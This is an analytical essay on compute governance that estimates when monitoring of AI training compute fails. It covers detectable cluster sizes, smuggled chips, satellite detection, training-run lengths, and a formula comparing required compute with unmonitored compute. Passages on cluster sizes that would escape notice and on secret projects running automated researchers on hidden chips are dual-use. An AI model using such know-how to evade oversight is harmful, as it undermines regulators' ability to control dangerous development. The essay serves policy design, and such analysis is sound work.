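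Taking chips away would slow research at once, though perhaps not by much. Davidson and Houlden cite interviews for the forecast *AI 2027* in which researchers guessed that having only a tenth of their compute would make them 40 per cent slower. If every further tenfold cut had the same effect, researchers with a thousandth of today's compute would still work at about a fifth of their present speed. But this extrapolates well beyond what the interviewers asked, and later cuts would presumably slow research more, because the first would remove the least useful experiments.

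Barnett's result looks more pessimistic about caps than these models do, partly because he asks whether the experiments in a successful paper would have fitted under a cap. The models cover the whole search, including the failures and the large tests researchers use to decide which papers to build on. That search can need a lot of compute even if each discovery needs little. It seems reasonable to guess that a freeze would roughly halve the rate at which R falls, measured in orders of magnitude, but nobody has observed AI research under a freeze.

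### Restricting the research

If R keeps falling under a cap, governments can also restrict the research itself. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett argues that they would probably have to do so to hold AI back for more than a few months. That is plausible if the margin is small or R falls by a factor of 60 a year. But if R falls by a factor of 3 a year, even a tenfold margin lasts two years.

The restrictions would cover research that makes AI more capable in general and research on training across scattered clusters, ideally leaving safer research alone. Governments could verify compliance by keeping track of researchers and regularly interviewing them about their work. But researchers might move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and states may be as unwilling to open secret research programmes to inspectors as they are to open military data centres. That unwillingness would be a problem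 even if no secret programme existed, because rivals would want proof that there wasn't one.

Barnett thinks it helps inspectors that fairly few people can currently make major advances, because a government that recruited them for a secret project might have trouble hiding their disappearance. But seven of the 36 innovations in his earlier paper came from universities, and the list includes work from Britain, Germany, Canada, Singapore and China. Inspectors who followed only the best-known people at the largest companies would have missed a good deal of this work.

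Interviews also work only if people do the research. Once AI systems can do it, a secret project can run copies of an AI system instead of hiring people whose recruitment might be noticed. Supervisors would then have to find the chips running those copies.

### When AI does the research

Automated researchers could also make R fall faster than it ever has. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that systems able to do all AI research might produce far better ones within months, without more chips. Measures based on compute would then quickly go out of date.

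Whether progress would keep accelerating depends on r, the number of times software quality doubles when total research effort doubles. Better software allows more or better automated researchers, so if r is above one, each doubling of software quality comes sooner than the last. Davidson and Houlden estimate r at 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. They lowered their estimate considerably because each new scale of hardware gave past researchers easy improvements to make, an advantage that researchers with a fixed stock of chips would lack.

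Davidson and Houlden think there is about a 60 per cent chance that this process would compress more than three years of AI progress into one. At recent rates, three years of progress is equivalent to a thousandfold increase in training compute. If all that progress went into reducing the compute needed to train the same system, R would drop from 10^28 to 10^25 in a year. Davidson and Houlden have little confidence in their exact numbers, several of which are guesses.

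The main objection is that automated researchers would run out of compute for experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) expresses the disagreement as a number, the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labour. If it is above one, extra labour can make up for missing experiments, for example through better experimental design. If it is below one, research effort has an upper limit however many automated researchers there are.

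They estimated the elasticity from how four AI companies adjusted their compute per employee between 2014 and 2024, as chips became cheaper relative to wages. The estimate was 2.58, which means thinking can easily replace compute. When they instead assumed that progress depends on the number of experiments close to the size of a company's largest models, the estimate fell to about zero, which means extra researchers would achieve almost nothing without extra experiments.

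Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations. Lacking better data, they also assumed that every company in every year used a third as much compute for research as for training, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. They warn that the second estimate in particular could be badly wrong. More recent theory hasn't settled the matter. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) accepts that a shortage of experimental compute could slow progress, but leaves this out of its model.

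The shortage may be less severe for someone trying to reduce the compute needed to reach a fixed capability than for a company trying to build the most capable model in the world. The company's experiments have to grow along with its models, whereas full-size tests at a fixed capability take less compute as R falls, so the same chips can run more of them.

A hidden developer would still be short of computing power. Davidson and Houlden assume that their AI research system gets as much done per operation as a human expert, so one H100 could do the work of about one researcher. A company with a million H100s could run the equivalent of about a million researchers. Someone who had obtained the system and hidden 200 H100s could run about 200, but would then have no chips left for experiments.

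## The largest training run that could go unnoticed

The 200 hidden H100s in the examples so far are an invented figure. The real number depends on what the supervisors watch, and it largely determines the unmonitored budget, F:

F = N × s × t

Here N is the number of chips one actor can run unnoticed, s is each chip's speed in use, and t is the length of the run. A realistic value of s for an H100 is 10^15 operations per second. This is half the chip's top speed of about 2 × 10^15 with 8-bit numbers, the format that most leading training runs use, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. Earlier sections assumed 4 × 10^14, so the figures here are 2.5 times as high. A supervisor should prefer the higher value, because a low one makes monitoring look safer than it is.

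At that speed, one H100 performs about 3 × 10^22 operations in a year. F then depends on the largest cluster that the supervisors would miss:

| Largest cluster missed | F for a one-year run (FLOP) | Power for the computers | What supervisors must watch to do better | Access they need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100-equivalents | 3 × 10^27 | 85 to 210 MW | large construction sites, cooling equipment, permits | none to the site |
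| 1,000 H100-equivalents | 3 × 10^25 | 0.85 to 2.1 MW | chip sales, customs and cloud records, electricity accounts | business records and a right to enter suspicious buildings |
| 16 H100-equivalents | 5 × 10^23 | 14 to 34 kW | almost every data-centre chip, from factory to scrap | a register of owners and inspections of ordinary offices |
| one gaming card | 3 × 10^21 to 1.3 × 10^22 | about 0.6 kW | home computers | private homes |

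The power figures for the first three rows come from two sites that Epoch AI has studied. Colossus 2, a SpaceXAI data centre in Memphis, uses 1,246 megawatts for the equivalent of 1.475 million H100s, or 0.85 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has less efficient chips and uses 2.1 kilowatts. Cooling and other overheads add 20 to 50 per cent.

Monitoring therefore becomes infeasible in stages, as R falls past each row of the table. Once R has fallen to 3 × 10^27, looking for the largest sites is no longer enough, but a government that can find every cluster of more than 1,000 chips can keep monitoring until R falls by another two orders of magnitude. If R falls by a factor of 10 a year, moving down one row gains about two years. If it falls by a factor of 3 a year, the gain is about four years.

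### Sites visible from above

In September 2024 the largest AI data centre had 100,000 H100-equivalents. The record has since doubled about every seven months, according to Epoch AI. A data centre with 100,000 H100-equivalents now has less than a tenth of the computing power of Colossus 2, but it still uses as much electricity as a small city.

Epoch AI finds such sites without special access. Its researchers start from news reports, company statements and building permits, then look for three features in satellite images: cooling units outside the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. They count the fans on the cooling units to estimate how much heat the site can remove, then use that to estimate its power use and number of chips. Epoch AI believes about 80 per cent of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. These estimates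 would be too imprecise for a legal threshold but are good enough to tell a site with 100,000 chips from one with 10,000.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* shows how much outsiders can learn about a site of nearly this size in China. Workers began clearing the land in October 2023. The first building was running by June 2025, judging by the coloured streaks that moving fans leave in satellite images. By August 2026 three buildings were running, with an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 MW of computing equipment. A supervisor would have had 20 months' warning before the first chips were in use and almost three years before the site reached its present size. But construction began with an official ceremony, and the local government announced later stages, so the case doesn't show whether outsiders would find a site that its owner wanted to hide.

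In December 2026 Epoch AI's database covered an estimated 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 per cent interval of 30 to 79 per cent. The rest may be missing because Epoch AI works mainly from public sources, concentrates on the United States and mostly leaves out sites that opened before 2024, rather than because anyone has hidden it. Epoch AI also warns that the database lacks many data centres below 100 MW, which together could hold a lot of computing power. At Colossus 2's efficiency, 100 MW runs about 118,000 H100-equivalents, so a fair guess is that this kind of search starts to miss many sites below about 100,000 chips. A government with better satellites and a larger staff should be able to find smaller sites.

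*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes satellite detection as feasible within a year, using ordinary and infrared images. Infrared can show that a building stays at a steady temperature because its chips run day and night. But the paper expresses doubt that images can distinguish AI data centres from other kinds. Epoch AI is more confident that they can, because AI chips produce unusually dense heat. At Horinger, it judged that two of the three construction zones were for AI, partly because the third lacked the necessary cooling. This disagreement matters little for the largest sites, since inspectors could visit every candidate. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) cites an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, which probably leaves out many company-owned and Chinese facilities.

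A regime with an F of 3 × 10^27 FLOP would still miss very large training runs. That is about six times the size of the largest run with a known total, xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI estimates at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

### A thousand chips

A cluster of 1,000 chips uses one or two megawatts. By Epoch AI's estimates, it would cost roughly $30 million to $80 million to build, which many companies and every government could afford. It is hard to tell from a building's power use what is inside. *How to Catch a GPU* points out that even a constant load of 10 MW, though visible to the electricity company, looks much like that of a paper mill, a chemical plant or a large hospital. There are between 10,000 and 30,000 data centres above 0.1 MW, and supermarkets, hotels and cold-storage warehouses have similar loads.

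Supervisors would need business records to narrow the search. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests collecting them from suppliers of specialised data-centre equipment as well as chip sellers, because an AI cluster needs more than chips. News reports and social media posts could also point to a site. Inspectors would then visit suspicious buildings and check them against the building plans for undeclared rooms, as nuclear inspectors do. *How to Catch a GPU* also discusses sensors that can help with underground sites, but as a way to confirm a suspicion, not to search for unknown facilities.

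This is much more intrusive than photographing a building from orbit. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that even basic facts, such as where a country's chips are and how much they can compute, might reveal other strategic information. If a state keeps its military data centres closed, its F is whatever those sites can hold, however carefully inspectors check private companies. Barnett cites the START treaties as a precedent, because the United States and the Soviet Union accepted invasive inspections of nuclear sites even though they deeply distrusted each other. He doubts leaders would accept anything similar for AI today, but thinks they might if they believed the alternative was a race to catastrophe.

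### Sixteen chips, and one

Sixteen H100s fit into two standard servers and use about as much power as a few electric ovens. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would allow clusters up to this size, measured by both computing speed and memory, to stay outside monitored data centres. If inspectors enforced that rule perfectly, F would be 5 × 10^23 FLOP for a one-year run, half the treaty's training limit.

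The treaty also requires monitoring of every training run above 10^22 FLOP. Sixteen H100s perform that many operations in about a week. The cluster limit alone therefore can't guarantee that supervisors would know about a run between 10^22 and 5 × 10^23 FLOP, so they would have to rely on declarations or other information.

Electricity records and satellite images are almost useless at this size, so supervisors have to track the chips themselves. They would need to know who owns nearly every data-centre chip, and owners would have to report each sale, move and disposal. Chips that report their own location would make this easier. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that the necessary protocols are fairly straightforward, but that current chips probably aren't secure enough for supervisors to trust the reports. Inspectors would also have to enter universities,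 hospitals and small businesses that have a couple of AI servers for ordinary reasons.

At the last level, the hardware is a gaming card that anyone can buy. NVIDIA's *GeForce RTX 5090* advertises 3,352 trillion AI operations per second, but that figure is for 4-bit numbers and assumes the chip can skip half the multiplications. For 8-bit arithmetic comparable to the H100's, *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090 Full Specs* gives 419 trillion, which is an eighth of the advertised figure and about a fifth of an H100's speed. At half that speed, the card performs 7 × 10^21 operations in a year. The range in the table runs from 3 × 10^21 with 16-bit numbers to 1.3 × 10^22 with a faster, less precise kind of 8-bit arithmetic.

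Seven times 10^21 operations is less than a tenth of what training GPT-3 took in 2020. The card's 32 gigabytes of memory may be a tighter limit than its speed. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so the card can comfortably train a model of about 2 billion parameters, far smaller than today's leading models. If a dangerous model could be that small, supervisors would have to know what people do on their home computers. No proposal for monitoring compute goes that far, and a free country would probably not accept one that did.

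### Chips outside any register

A regime that relies on a register also depends on how complete the register is. N can't exceed the number of unregistered chips an actor can get, even if a larger cluster would escape notice.

The best-studied unregistered chips are those smuggled into China in violation of US export controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that they amounted to 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That is about 3 per cent of the world's stock and a third of China's. The researchers reached this number from two directions:

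- **Chips leaving legal supply chains.** Indictments and press investigations describe missing or diverted chips equivalent to about 282,000 H100s. Two cases make up nine tenths of the total, and courts have not yet tested most of the allegations. The researchers guessed that about a quarter of all smuggling comes to light, discounted the allegations for possible errors, and got a median of 530,000.
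- **Chips on sale in China.** The researchers multiplied the estimated number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells in a year. They then added an allowance for chips that never pass through a seller, which brought the median to 700,000.

The medians are close, but the top of each interval is about ten times the bottom, and both estimates draw on some of the same press reports. Trade statistics give some independent support. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. In the largest alleged case, $2.5 billion of servers held about 141,000 H100-equivalents. At that price, the $3.2 billion discrepancy would correspond to about 180,000 H100-equivalents through Malaysia alone.

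F is much smaller than this stock suggests. Gathered in one place, 660,000 H100-equivalents would form one of the largest data centres in the world, which would be visible in satellite images. The size of a hidden run depends more on how many chips a single buyer can collect. The think tank CNAS (2025) found that sellers on Chinese online marketplaces who stated their stock had an average of about 1,200 chips per listing for complete servers and 400 for separate cards. CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable. Press reports collected by Epoch AI mention typical orders of 200 to 300 chips and a single order of 2,000. One order for 2,400 chips was large enough to trigger an on-site inspection by Nvidia. This evidence suggests an N of hundreds to a few thousand for private buyers, close to the second row of the table, though a government could gather many more.

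Smuggled chips are missing from American records, but selling them is legal inside China, so a Chinese government that joined an agreement could order their owners to register them. An agreement without China would leave these chips outside the register.

A few companies own most of the AI chips sold legally. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. About 72 per cent of the capacity sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, so American law alone could require most of it to be registered. Watching only the companies that train the best-known models wouldn't be enough, however, because the five developers with the most computing power probably had access to less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025, according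 to Epoch AI.

Concentrated ownership offers limited reassurance, because a hidden run needs only a certain number of chips, however small their share of the world's total. If 660,000 is 3 per cent, the world had about 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and more than 6 million of them were outside those five companies. Epoch AI can't assign a "significant minority" of the world's chips to any named group of owners. A register that missed one chip in 10,000 would leave out about 2,200. To leave out fewer than 16, it could miss no more than about one in a million. These figures are upper limits on how many unregistered chips one actor could have, because the missing chips would probably belong to many different people. But the limits rise as the stock grows, and Epoch AI finds that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

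N is also based on the assumption that the chips work together in one place, but Barnett notes that developers are getting better at spreading a single training run across many small sites.

### Faster chips

F can rise even if N stays the same, because new chips are faster. A limit on the number of chips would allow this. A limit set in H100-equivalents, such as the 16 in Scher and colleagues' treaty, keeps F constant because it allows fewer chips as chips improve. The two units can give quite different totals. In the largest alleged smuggling case, about 80,000 chips amounted to 141,000 H100-equivalents, because around half were Nvidia's newer B200.

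Supervisors who look for high power use face the same problem. The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months, while the record for power has doubled only every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. These rates imply that each year the largest sites get about 1.4 times as much computing from each megawatt as the year before. If supervisors reliably notice any site above a fixed power level, F rises at about that rate. The two records cover only two years and a handful of sites, so the figure is rough.

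For an actor with a fixed amount of money, the price of computing matters instead. In 2022, Epoch AI researchers estimated that operations per dollar grow by a factor of about 1.3 a year, which would raise F tenfold in eight years. Better hardware therefore brings the crossing date closer, but much less than better methods do, even if those methods reduce R by only a factor of 3 a year.

### How long a run can last

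The table assumes a run of one year. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, argue that developers in a fast-moving field have little reason to train for much longer. A developer who wants the best possible model by a certain date can start now or wait for better chips and methods. Waiting makes every remaining day of training more productive but leaves fewer days. With ten months left, another month of waiting gives up a tenth of the training time, so it pays only if a month of progress is worth more than that. If progress multiplies the value of a day's training by a factor g each year, the gain and the loss balance when the length of the run is:

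L = 1 ÷ ln g (in years)

Sevilla and colleagues calculated this for several kinds of progress:

| What the developer gains by waiting | Combined factor per year | Longest worthwhile run |
|---|---|---|
| better hardware | 1.3 | 3.6 years |
| better hardware and methods | 2.3 | 1.2 years |
| better hardware and a bigger budget | 3.7 | 9.1 months |
| all three | 6.4 | 6.5 months |

In 2026 they added a case in which the developer benefits from all three but can install new hardware during the run. In that case, the longest worthwhile run is 10.2 months.

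*Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"* (2023) compared the argument with 95 real training runs. The longest took six months, so most of the limits held. But the average run used a chip that was two and a half years out of date, and researchers who answered questions said they didn't plan around future hardware in this way. The limits may be about right even though the explanation is wrong. Developers have other reasons to keep runs short, such as competition and breakdowns. Sevilla and colleagues mention that Meta could rarely train its OPT model for more than a day or two without a failure.

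The argument also applies to a hidden developer, except that this developer has a fixed set of chips and gains only from better methods. The same formula then gives the run length that lets the developer reach a particular capability soonest. If methods improve by a factor of 10 a year, the best length is about five months, and if they improve by a factor of 3, it is about eleven months. One year is therefore a slightly generous assumption as long as research continues at close to its recent pace.

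A treaty that halts AI development would remove the reason to wait. If restrictions on research slowed progress to a factor of 1.1 a year, the best run length would be more than ten years, and if progress stopped completely there would be no limit. The hidden developer would also have no competitors who could overtake its model before it was finished. The six-month record is weak evidence for this situation because it comes from developers who were racing each other.

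Longer runs increase F only in proportion to their length. A cluster of 16 H100s performs 5 × 10^23 FLOP in one year and 5 × 10^24 in ten, passing the treaty's limit of 10^24 after two years. Running for ten years instead of one therefore raises F by one order of magnitude, whereas adding 984 chips would raise it by almost two. A ten-year run also gives the supervisors ten years to find the cluster, while inspectors who visit once a year could miss a run that takes five months.

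## From the estimates to a date when monitoring fails

Monitoring fails once the compute needed for dangerous AI no longer exceeds the amount people can use without being monitored. That date can be calculated from estimates of both amounts and how fast each is changing. The estimates are too uncertain to give a single date, but they give a range, and the calculation shows which uncertainties matter most.

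### The formula

Suppose R falls by the same factor every year and F grows by the same factor every year. On a logarithmic scale both are then straight lines, and t years from now:

log10 R(t) = log10 R − g × t

log10 F(t) = log10 F + h × t

R and F without a date stand for today's values. Here g is the yearly fall in R and h the yearly growth of F, both in orders of magnitude. A requirement that falls by a factor of 10 a year has a g of 1, and one that falls by a factor of 3 has a g of 0.48. Monitoring fails when the lines meet, and setting the two expressions equal gives the time until then:

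years left = (log10 R − log10 F) ÷ (g + h)

The numerator is the margin, and the denominator is how much of that margin is lost each year. If the result is negative, R is already below F and monitoring under that regime has failed.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives an example in chips. If R falls by a factor of 3 a year, a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 takes about 1,000 in 2024. By about 2028, the same trend would reduce the number to 16, the size of the largest cluster that the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored.

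How much an error in R matters depends on how fast R falls:

| Yearly fall in R | g | Years per order of magnitude in R, if F is constant | The same, if F grows by a factor of 1.4 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| factor of 3 | 0.48 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| factor of 10 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| factor of 60 | 1.78 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

Overestimating R a thousandfold makes the estimated date three years too late at a factor of 10 a year, and more than six years too late at a factor of 3. Growth in F matters mainly when methods improve slowly, because it then makes up a larger part of the total.

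Lowering F by an order of magnitude delays the date by as much as raising R by an order of magnitude would. A government can therefore estimate how many years a stricter regime would gain from how far the regime lowers F and how fast the margin is shrinking. It doesn't need to know R, provided that R hasn't already fallen below the new F.

### Nine cases

The following example uses illustrative inputs, with F constant at 10^24 FLOP. About 32 H100s perform that many operations in a year at the speed assumed for hidden clusters. A regime with this F would also have to cover rented chips. According to Epoch AI's *compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, cloud customers can often get hundreds or even a few thousand GPUs for weeks or months, enough for a run of roughly 10^24 FLOP.

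Let R be 10^25, 10^28 or 10^32 FLOP, each with a probability of one third. The lowest value is only about twice what the best-documented open-weight models took to train, and the highest is roughly where the middle of Cotra's distribution ends up after six years at a factor of 3 a year. Let R fall by a factor of 2, 10 or 50 a year, with probabilities of one quarter, one half and one quarter. Those are the best guess and the two ends of the interval that Anson Ho gave for Epoch AI. Dividing each margin by each rate gives the years left:

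| R today (FLOP) | Margin | Factor of 2 a year | Factor of 10 a year | Factor of 50 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 1 | 3.3 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 10^28 | 4 | 13.3 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| 10^32 | 8 | 26.6 | 8.0 | 4.7 |

If R and the rate are independent, each case in the middle column has a probability of one sixth, and each of the others has a probability of one twelfth. Monitoring fails within five years in six of the nine cases, which have a combined probability of 67 per cent. It lasts more than ten years in two cases, with a combined probability of 17 per cent. In the remaining case, which also has a probability of 17 per cent, it lasts eight years. The median time until monitoring fails is four years.

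R and the rate contribute about equally to the spread. Going from the lowest R to the highest multiplies the time by eight, and going from the fastest rate to the slowest multiplies it by almost six.

The 67 per cent figure depends heavily on the weights. Someone who thinks 10^25 is far too low and splits the probability evenly between 10^28 and 10^32 gets a 50 per cent chance that monitoring fails within five years and a 25 per cent chance that it lasts more than ten. The three values of R could also apply to different dangers. Monitoring might then stop working for one danger many years before it stopped working for another, so no single date would describe both.

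### Stricter inspections or slower research

If supervisors lower F to 10^22 FLOP, every margin grows by two orders of magnitude:

| R today (FLOP) | Factor of 2 a year | Factor of 10 a year | Factor of 50 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 10.0 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| 10^28 | 19.9 | 6.0 | 3.5 |
| 10^32 | 33.2 | 10.0 | 5.9 |
| Years gained | 6.6 | 2.0 | 1.2 |

Under the stricter regime, the probability that monitoring fails within five years drops from 67 to 33 per cent. The probability that it lasts clearly more than ten years stays at 17 per cent, but there is now a 25 per cent probability that it lasts almost exactly ten. On average, monitoring lasts three years longer.

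To gain those years, supervisors would have to account for individual chips, because a single H100 performs 10^22 operations in about four months. Even a gaming card running for a year would be close to mattering. The gain is also smallest where governments would need it most, since at a factor of 50 a year all this inspection would add 14 months.

A looser regime, in which supervisors can find only clusters of more than 1,000 H100s, does worse. F is then about 3 × 10^25 for a one-year run. The probability of failure within five years is still 67 per cent, but in half of those cases R is already below F, so monitoring fails from the start.

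Governments could also try to slow the fall of R. A freeze on computing power might halve g, though that is a guess nobody has been able to test. If it did, every time in the original table would double. The probability of failure within five years would drop to 33 per cent, the same as with the hundredfold lower F, but the probability of lasting more than ten years would rise to 33 per cent, and the average gain would be more than six years instead of three. With both measures, only one of the nine cases fails within five years, and the probability of failure by then drops to 8 per cent.

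Stricter inspections add a fixed number of orders of magnitude to the margin, so the proportional gain is largest when the margin is small. Slower research makes the remaining margin last longer, which does little for a government that starts with almost none.

### Averages and linked uncertainties

In the example, the average of the nine cases, weighted by their probabilities, is 6.4 years. Averaging the inputs first gives a margin of 4.3 orders of magnitude and a g of exactly 1, and a single calculation from those averages gives 4.3 years, which is too low.

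The shortcut goes wrong because the margin is divided by the rate. With a margin of one order of magnitude, a rate of a factor of 10 a year leaves one year. Slowing the rate to a factor of 2 adds 2.3 years, but raising it to a factor of 50 removes only 0.4. The slow cases therefore add more time than the fast ones remove, which is an instance of Jensen's inequality. Averaging the yearly factors instead of their logarithms makes the error worse. The average of 2, 10 and 50, with the same weights, is 18, and a factor of 18 a year gives only 3.5 years.

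The correct average of 6.4 years isn't a good planning figure either, because more than two of those years come from the single case with 26.6 years left, which has a probability of 8 per cent. A government that needs monitoring to work until some date should care more about the probability that it fails before then.

The example also treats R and the rate as independent, which they probably aren't. Converting Cotra's estimate to today's methods linked a low R to fast progress. The technology may link them too, since R may fall at the faster catch-up rate if a danger is close to what models can already do.

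To see how much this matters, keep the same probabilities for each R and each rate, but pair low values of R with fast progress and high values with slow progress as far as possible:

| | Independent | Linked |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of one year or less | 25% | 33% |
| Probability of five years or less | 67% | 67% |
| Probability of more than 25 years | 8% | 25% |
| Average | 6.4 years | 8.9 years |

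The link pairs the smallest margins with the largest rates and the largest margins with the smallest rates. Dividing margin by rate therefore gives very short and very long times more often, but the five-year figure doesn't change.

Scale-dependent improvements would work against this, because a high R would fall quickly at first and more slowly as it approached F. Suppose R falls by one order of magnitude a year while it is above 10^26 and by half an order a year below that. Starting from 10^25, 10^28 and 10^32, R then takes two, six and ten years to reach F, instead of one, four and eight. The longest time is five times the shortest, instead of eight times.

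Automated research would instead speed up progress. Fitting three years of progress into one would make the crossing date two years earlier, whatever the usual rate, unless monitoring would have failed before then anyway.

### What published forecasts assume

Most published statements about how long monitoring can work don't give an R or an F. Some give enough detail to recover them.

In June, Wiblin and Harris (2023) wrote in their introduction to *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era*, a podcast interview, that there was "only a decade or two left" before a home computer could train what had once needed a supercomputer. In the interview, Robert Wiblin spoke of a shorter period, "a five- or 10-year era", with Heim, who was then at the Centre for the Governance of AI.

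Heim did the arithmetic for a particular case, the time until somebody could train a model like GPT-4 for $100,000 instead of roughly $100 million. He assumed that better methods halve the compute requirement every year and that a dollar buys twice as much computing every two years. The cost has to fall by three orders of magnitude, so the formula gives:

3 ÷ (0.30 + 0.15) ≈ 6.6 years

Heim said seven to eight years. He thought even this was probably too soon, because good ideas might get harder to find, companies had stopped publishing their methods, and the rate he used came from image recognition. A small buyer might also run out of memory before operations. Wiblin replied that such obstacles add little time when costs fall exponentially. If the cost of training had to fall by another factor of four, he said, that would take only a year or two more. The formula gives 1.3 years.

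GPT-4 took an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so a thousandth of its budget bought about 2 × 10^22 in 2023. Neither Heim nor Wiblin considered GPT-4 very dangerous. Wiblin was more worried about its next two successors and assumed that each would cost ten times as much as the last. Adding those two orders of magnitude to the margin gives 11 years, close to the bottom of "a decade or two". At Heim's rates, 10 to 20 years corresponds to a margin of 4.5 to 9 orders of magnitude and an R between about 7 × 10^26 and 2 × 10^31 FLOP in 2023. If R has instead been falling by a factor of 10 a year, the same margins last only four to eight years, until between 2027 and 2031. The optimism in "a decade or two" therefore comes mostly from the slow rate of progress rather than a high R. A real home computer would have a smaller budget than $100,000, though, so the same margins would correspond to a somewhat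 lower R.

In *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation*, Scharre (2024) used newer rates for language models. He assumed that the required compute halves every 8.4 months and that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years, so g is 0.43 and h is 0.14. On those trends, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP in 2028 would perform as well as one trained with 10^26 in 2024. The cost of training a model to that level would fall from $155 million to about $10 million in 2026 and less than $1 million in 2028.

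With an R of 10^26 in 2024 and a constant F of 10^24, the formula gives 4.7 years, which matches Scharre's date of 2028. His 95 per cent interval for the halving time runs from 5.3 to 13 months, and that range alone moves the date to anywhere from about the end of 2026 to 2031. But Scharre chose 10^26 FLOP because it was the reporting threshold in President Biden's executive order, not as an estimate of R, and he calls the risks of models that size "entirely unknown". His projection shows how fast the computing power needed for a given capability falls. It gives a date when monitoring fails only if a 10^26 model from 2024 would have been dangerous, and the models that developers have since trained at around that size suggest it would not.

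Scharre also considers actors who can't buy better chips, for example because of export controls, which sets h to zero in the formula. The cost of a given capability then takes seven years, instead of a little over five, to fall a thousandfold. He concludes that such controls delay the spread of a capability by only a few years as long as better methods remain available to everyone.

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast something that sounds similar but answers a different question. They estimate how many released models will be above the legal thresholds by the end of 2028:

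| Threshold (FLOP) | Median forecast | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| 10^26 | 81 | 45 to 148 |
| 10^27 | 27 | 9 to 56 |
| 10^28 | 3 | 0 to 8 |

In April 2025 only about 30 models had been trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. To forecast how many there will be, Kumar and Manning project the total computing power used for AI, assume that 30 to 40 per cent of it goes into training released models, and divide that share among models of different sizes in the proportions seen between 2017 and 2023. When they tested the method on 2020–2023, their intervals contained all the actual counts, but they had fitted the method partly to data from those years.

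The forecast estimates how many models a regulator will have to supervise. It contains no R or F, and since it counts published models, a hidden run wouldn't appear in it. A fixed threshold can fail in both ways at once, covering more and more ordinary models as budgets grow while better methods let developers train a dangerous model below it. Kumar and Manning point out that a threshold tied to the largest existing model would consistently cover 14 to 16 new models a year. That would keep the regulator's workload stable but wouldn't stop hidden runs.

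Other publications describe the problem without giving a date. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) expects new methods to make any fixed threshold outdated "soon" and wants regulators to be able to revise it quickly. GovAI's *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities* expects only a short "critical period" between when the first large developer reaches a capability and when many groups with fewer resources do. *How to Catch a GPU* treats each threshold as a snapshot, but says that finding hidden chips would probably be the first part of enforcement to fail as the threshold falls.

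| Source | R | F | g and h | Time stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiblin and Harris, Heim's calculation | GPT-4, about 2 × 10^25 in 2023 | $100,000, about 2 × 10^22 in 2023 | 0.30 and 0.15 | 7 to 8 years |
| Wiblin and Harris, introduction | not stated; 7 × 10^26 to 2 × 10^31 at Heim's rates | a home computer | not stated | 10 to 20 years |
| Scharre | a 10^26 model of 2024, danger unknown | not stated; 10^24 or $1 million as points of comparison | 0.43 and 0.14 | about 4 years |
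| Kumar and Manning | none | none | none | model counts to the end of 2028 |

### If a new method makes R drop

The formula assumes steady progress, but R could drop suddenly. Barnett calls a dramatically more efficient approach to AI more speculative than continued progress, but says it could make training thresholds obsolete. He sees no sharp line between the two possibilities, since an unusually good ordinary improvement would have some of the same effect.

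A hundredfold drop in R shortens the time left by two years if R is otherwise falling tenfold a year, and by almost seven years if it is otherwise halving each year. A method as efficient as the one Byrnes thinks possible would lower R to between 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP. If F is 10^24, monitoring would fail as soon as a hidden developer learned the method, which might be some time after its discovery if the discoverer kept it secret.

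If the chance of such a discovery is a constant 5 per cent a year, an invented figure, then adding this risk to the nine cases raises the probability of failure within five years only from 67 to 74 per cent. The probability of lasting more than ten years falls from 17 to 10 per cent. The case with 26.6 years left is affected most, because the chance of going that long without the discovery is only about one in four.

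Sudden drops therefore matter most to people who expect monitoring to work for decades, and less to those who already expect it to fail within five years. A very strict regime would offer some protection. If F were 10^22, a drop in the computing power needed to 10^24 would still leave a gap of two orders of magnitude. If that gap then shrank by a factor of 10 a year, governments would have two years to find another solution.

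### If somebody releases the model first

The release of a dangerous open-weight model would end the calculation early. The time until a large company can train such a model follows from a similar formula. C is the size of the largest training run, and c is its yearly growth in orders of magnitude:

years until the first dangerous model = (log10 R − log10 C) ÷ (g + c)

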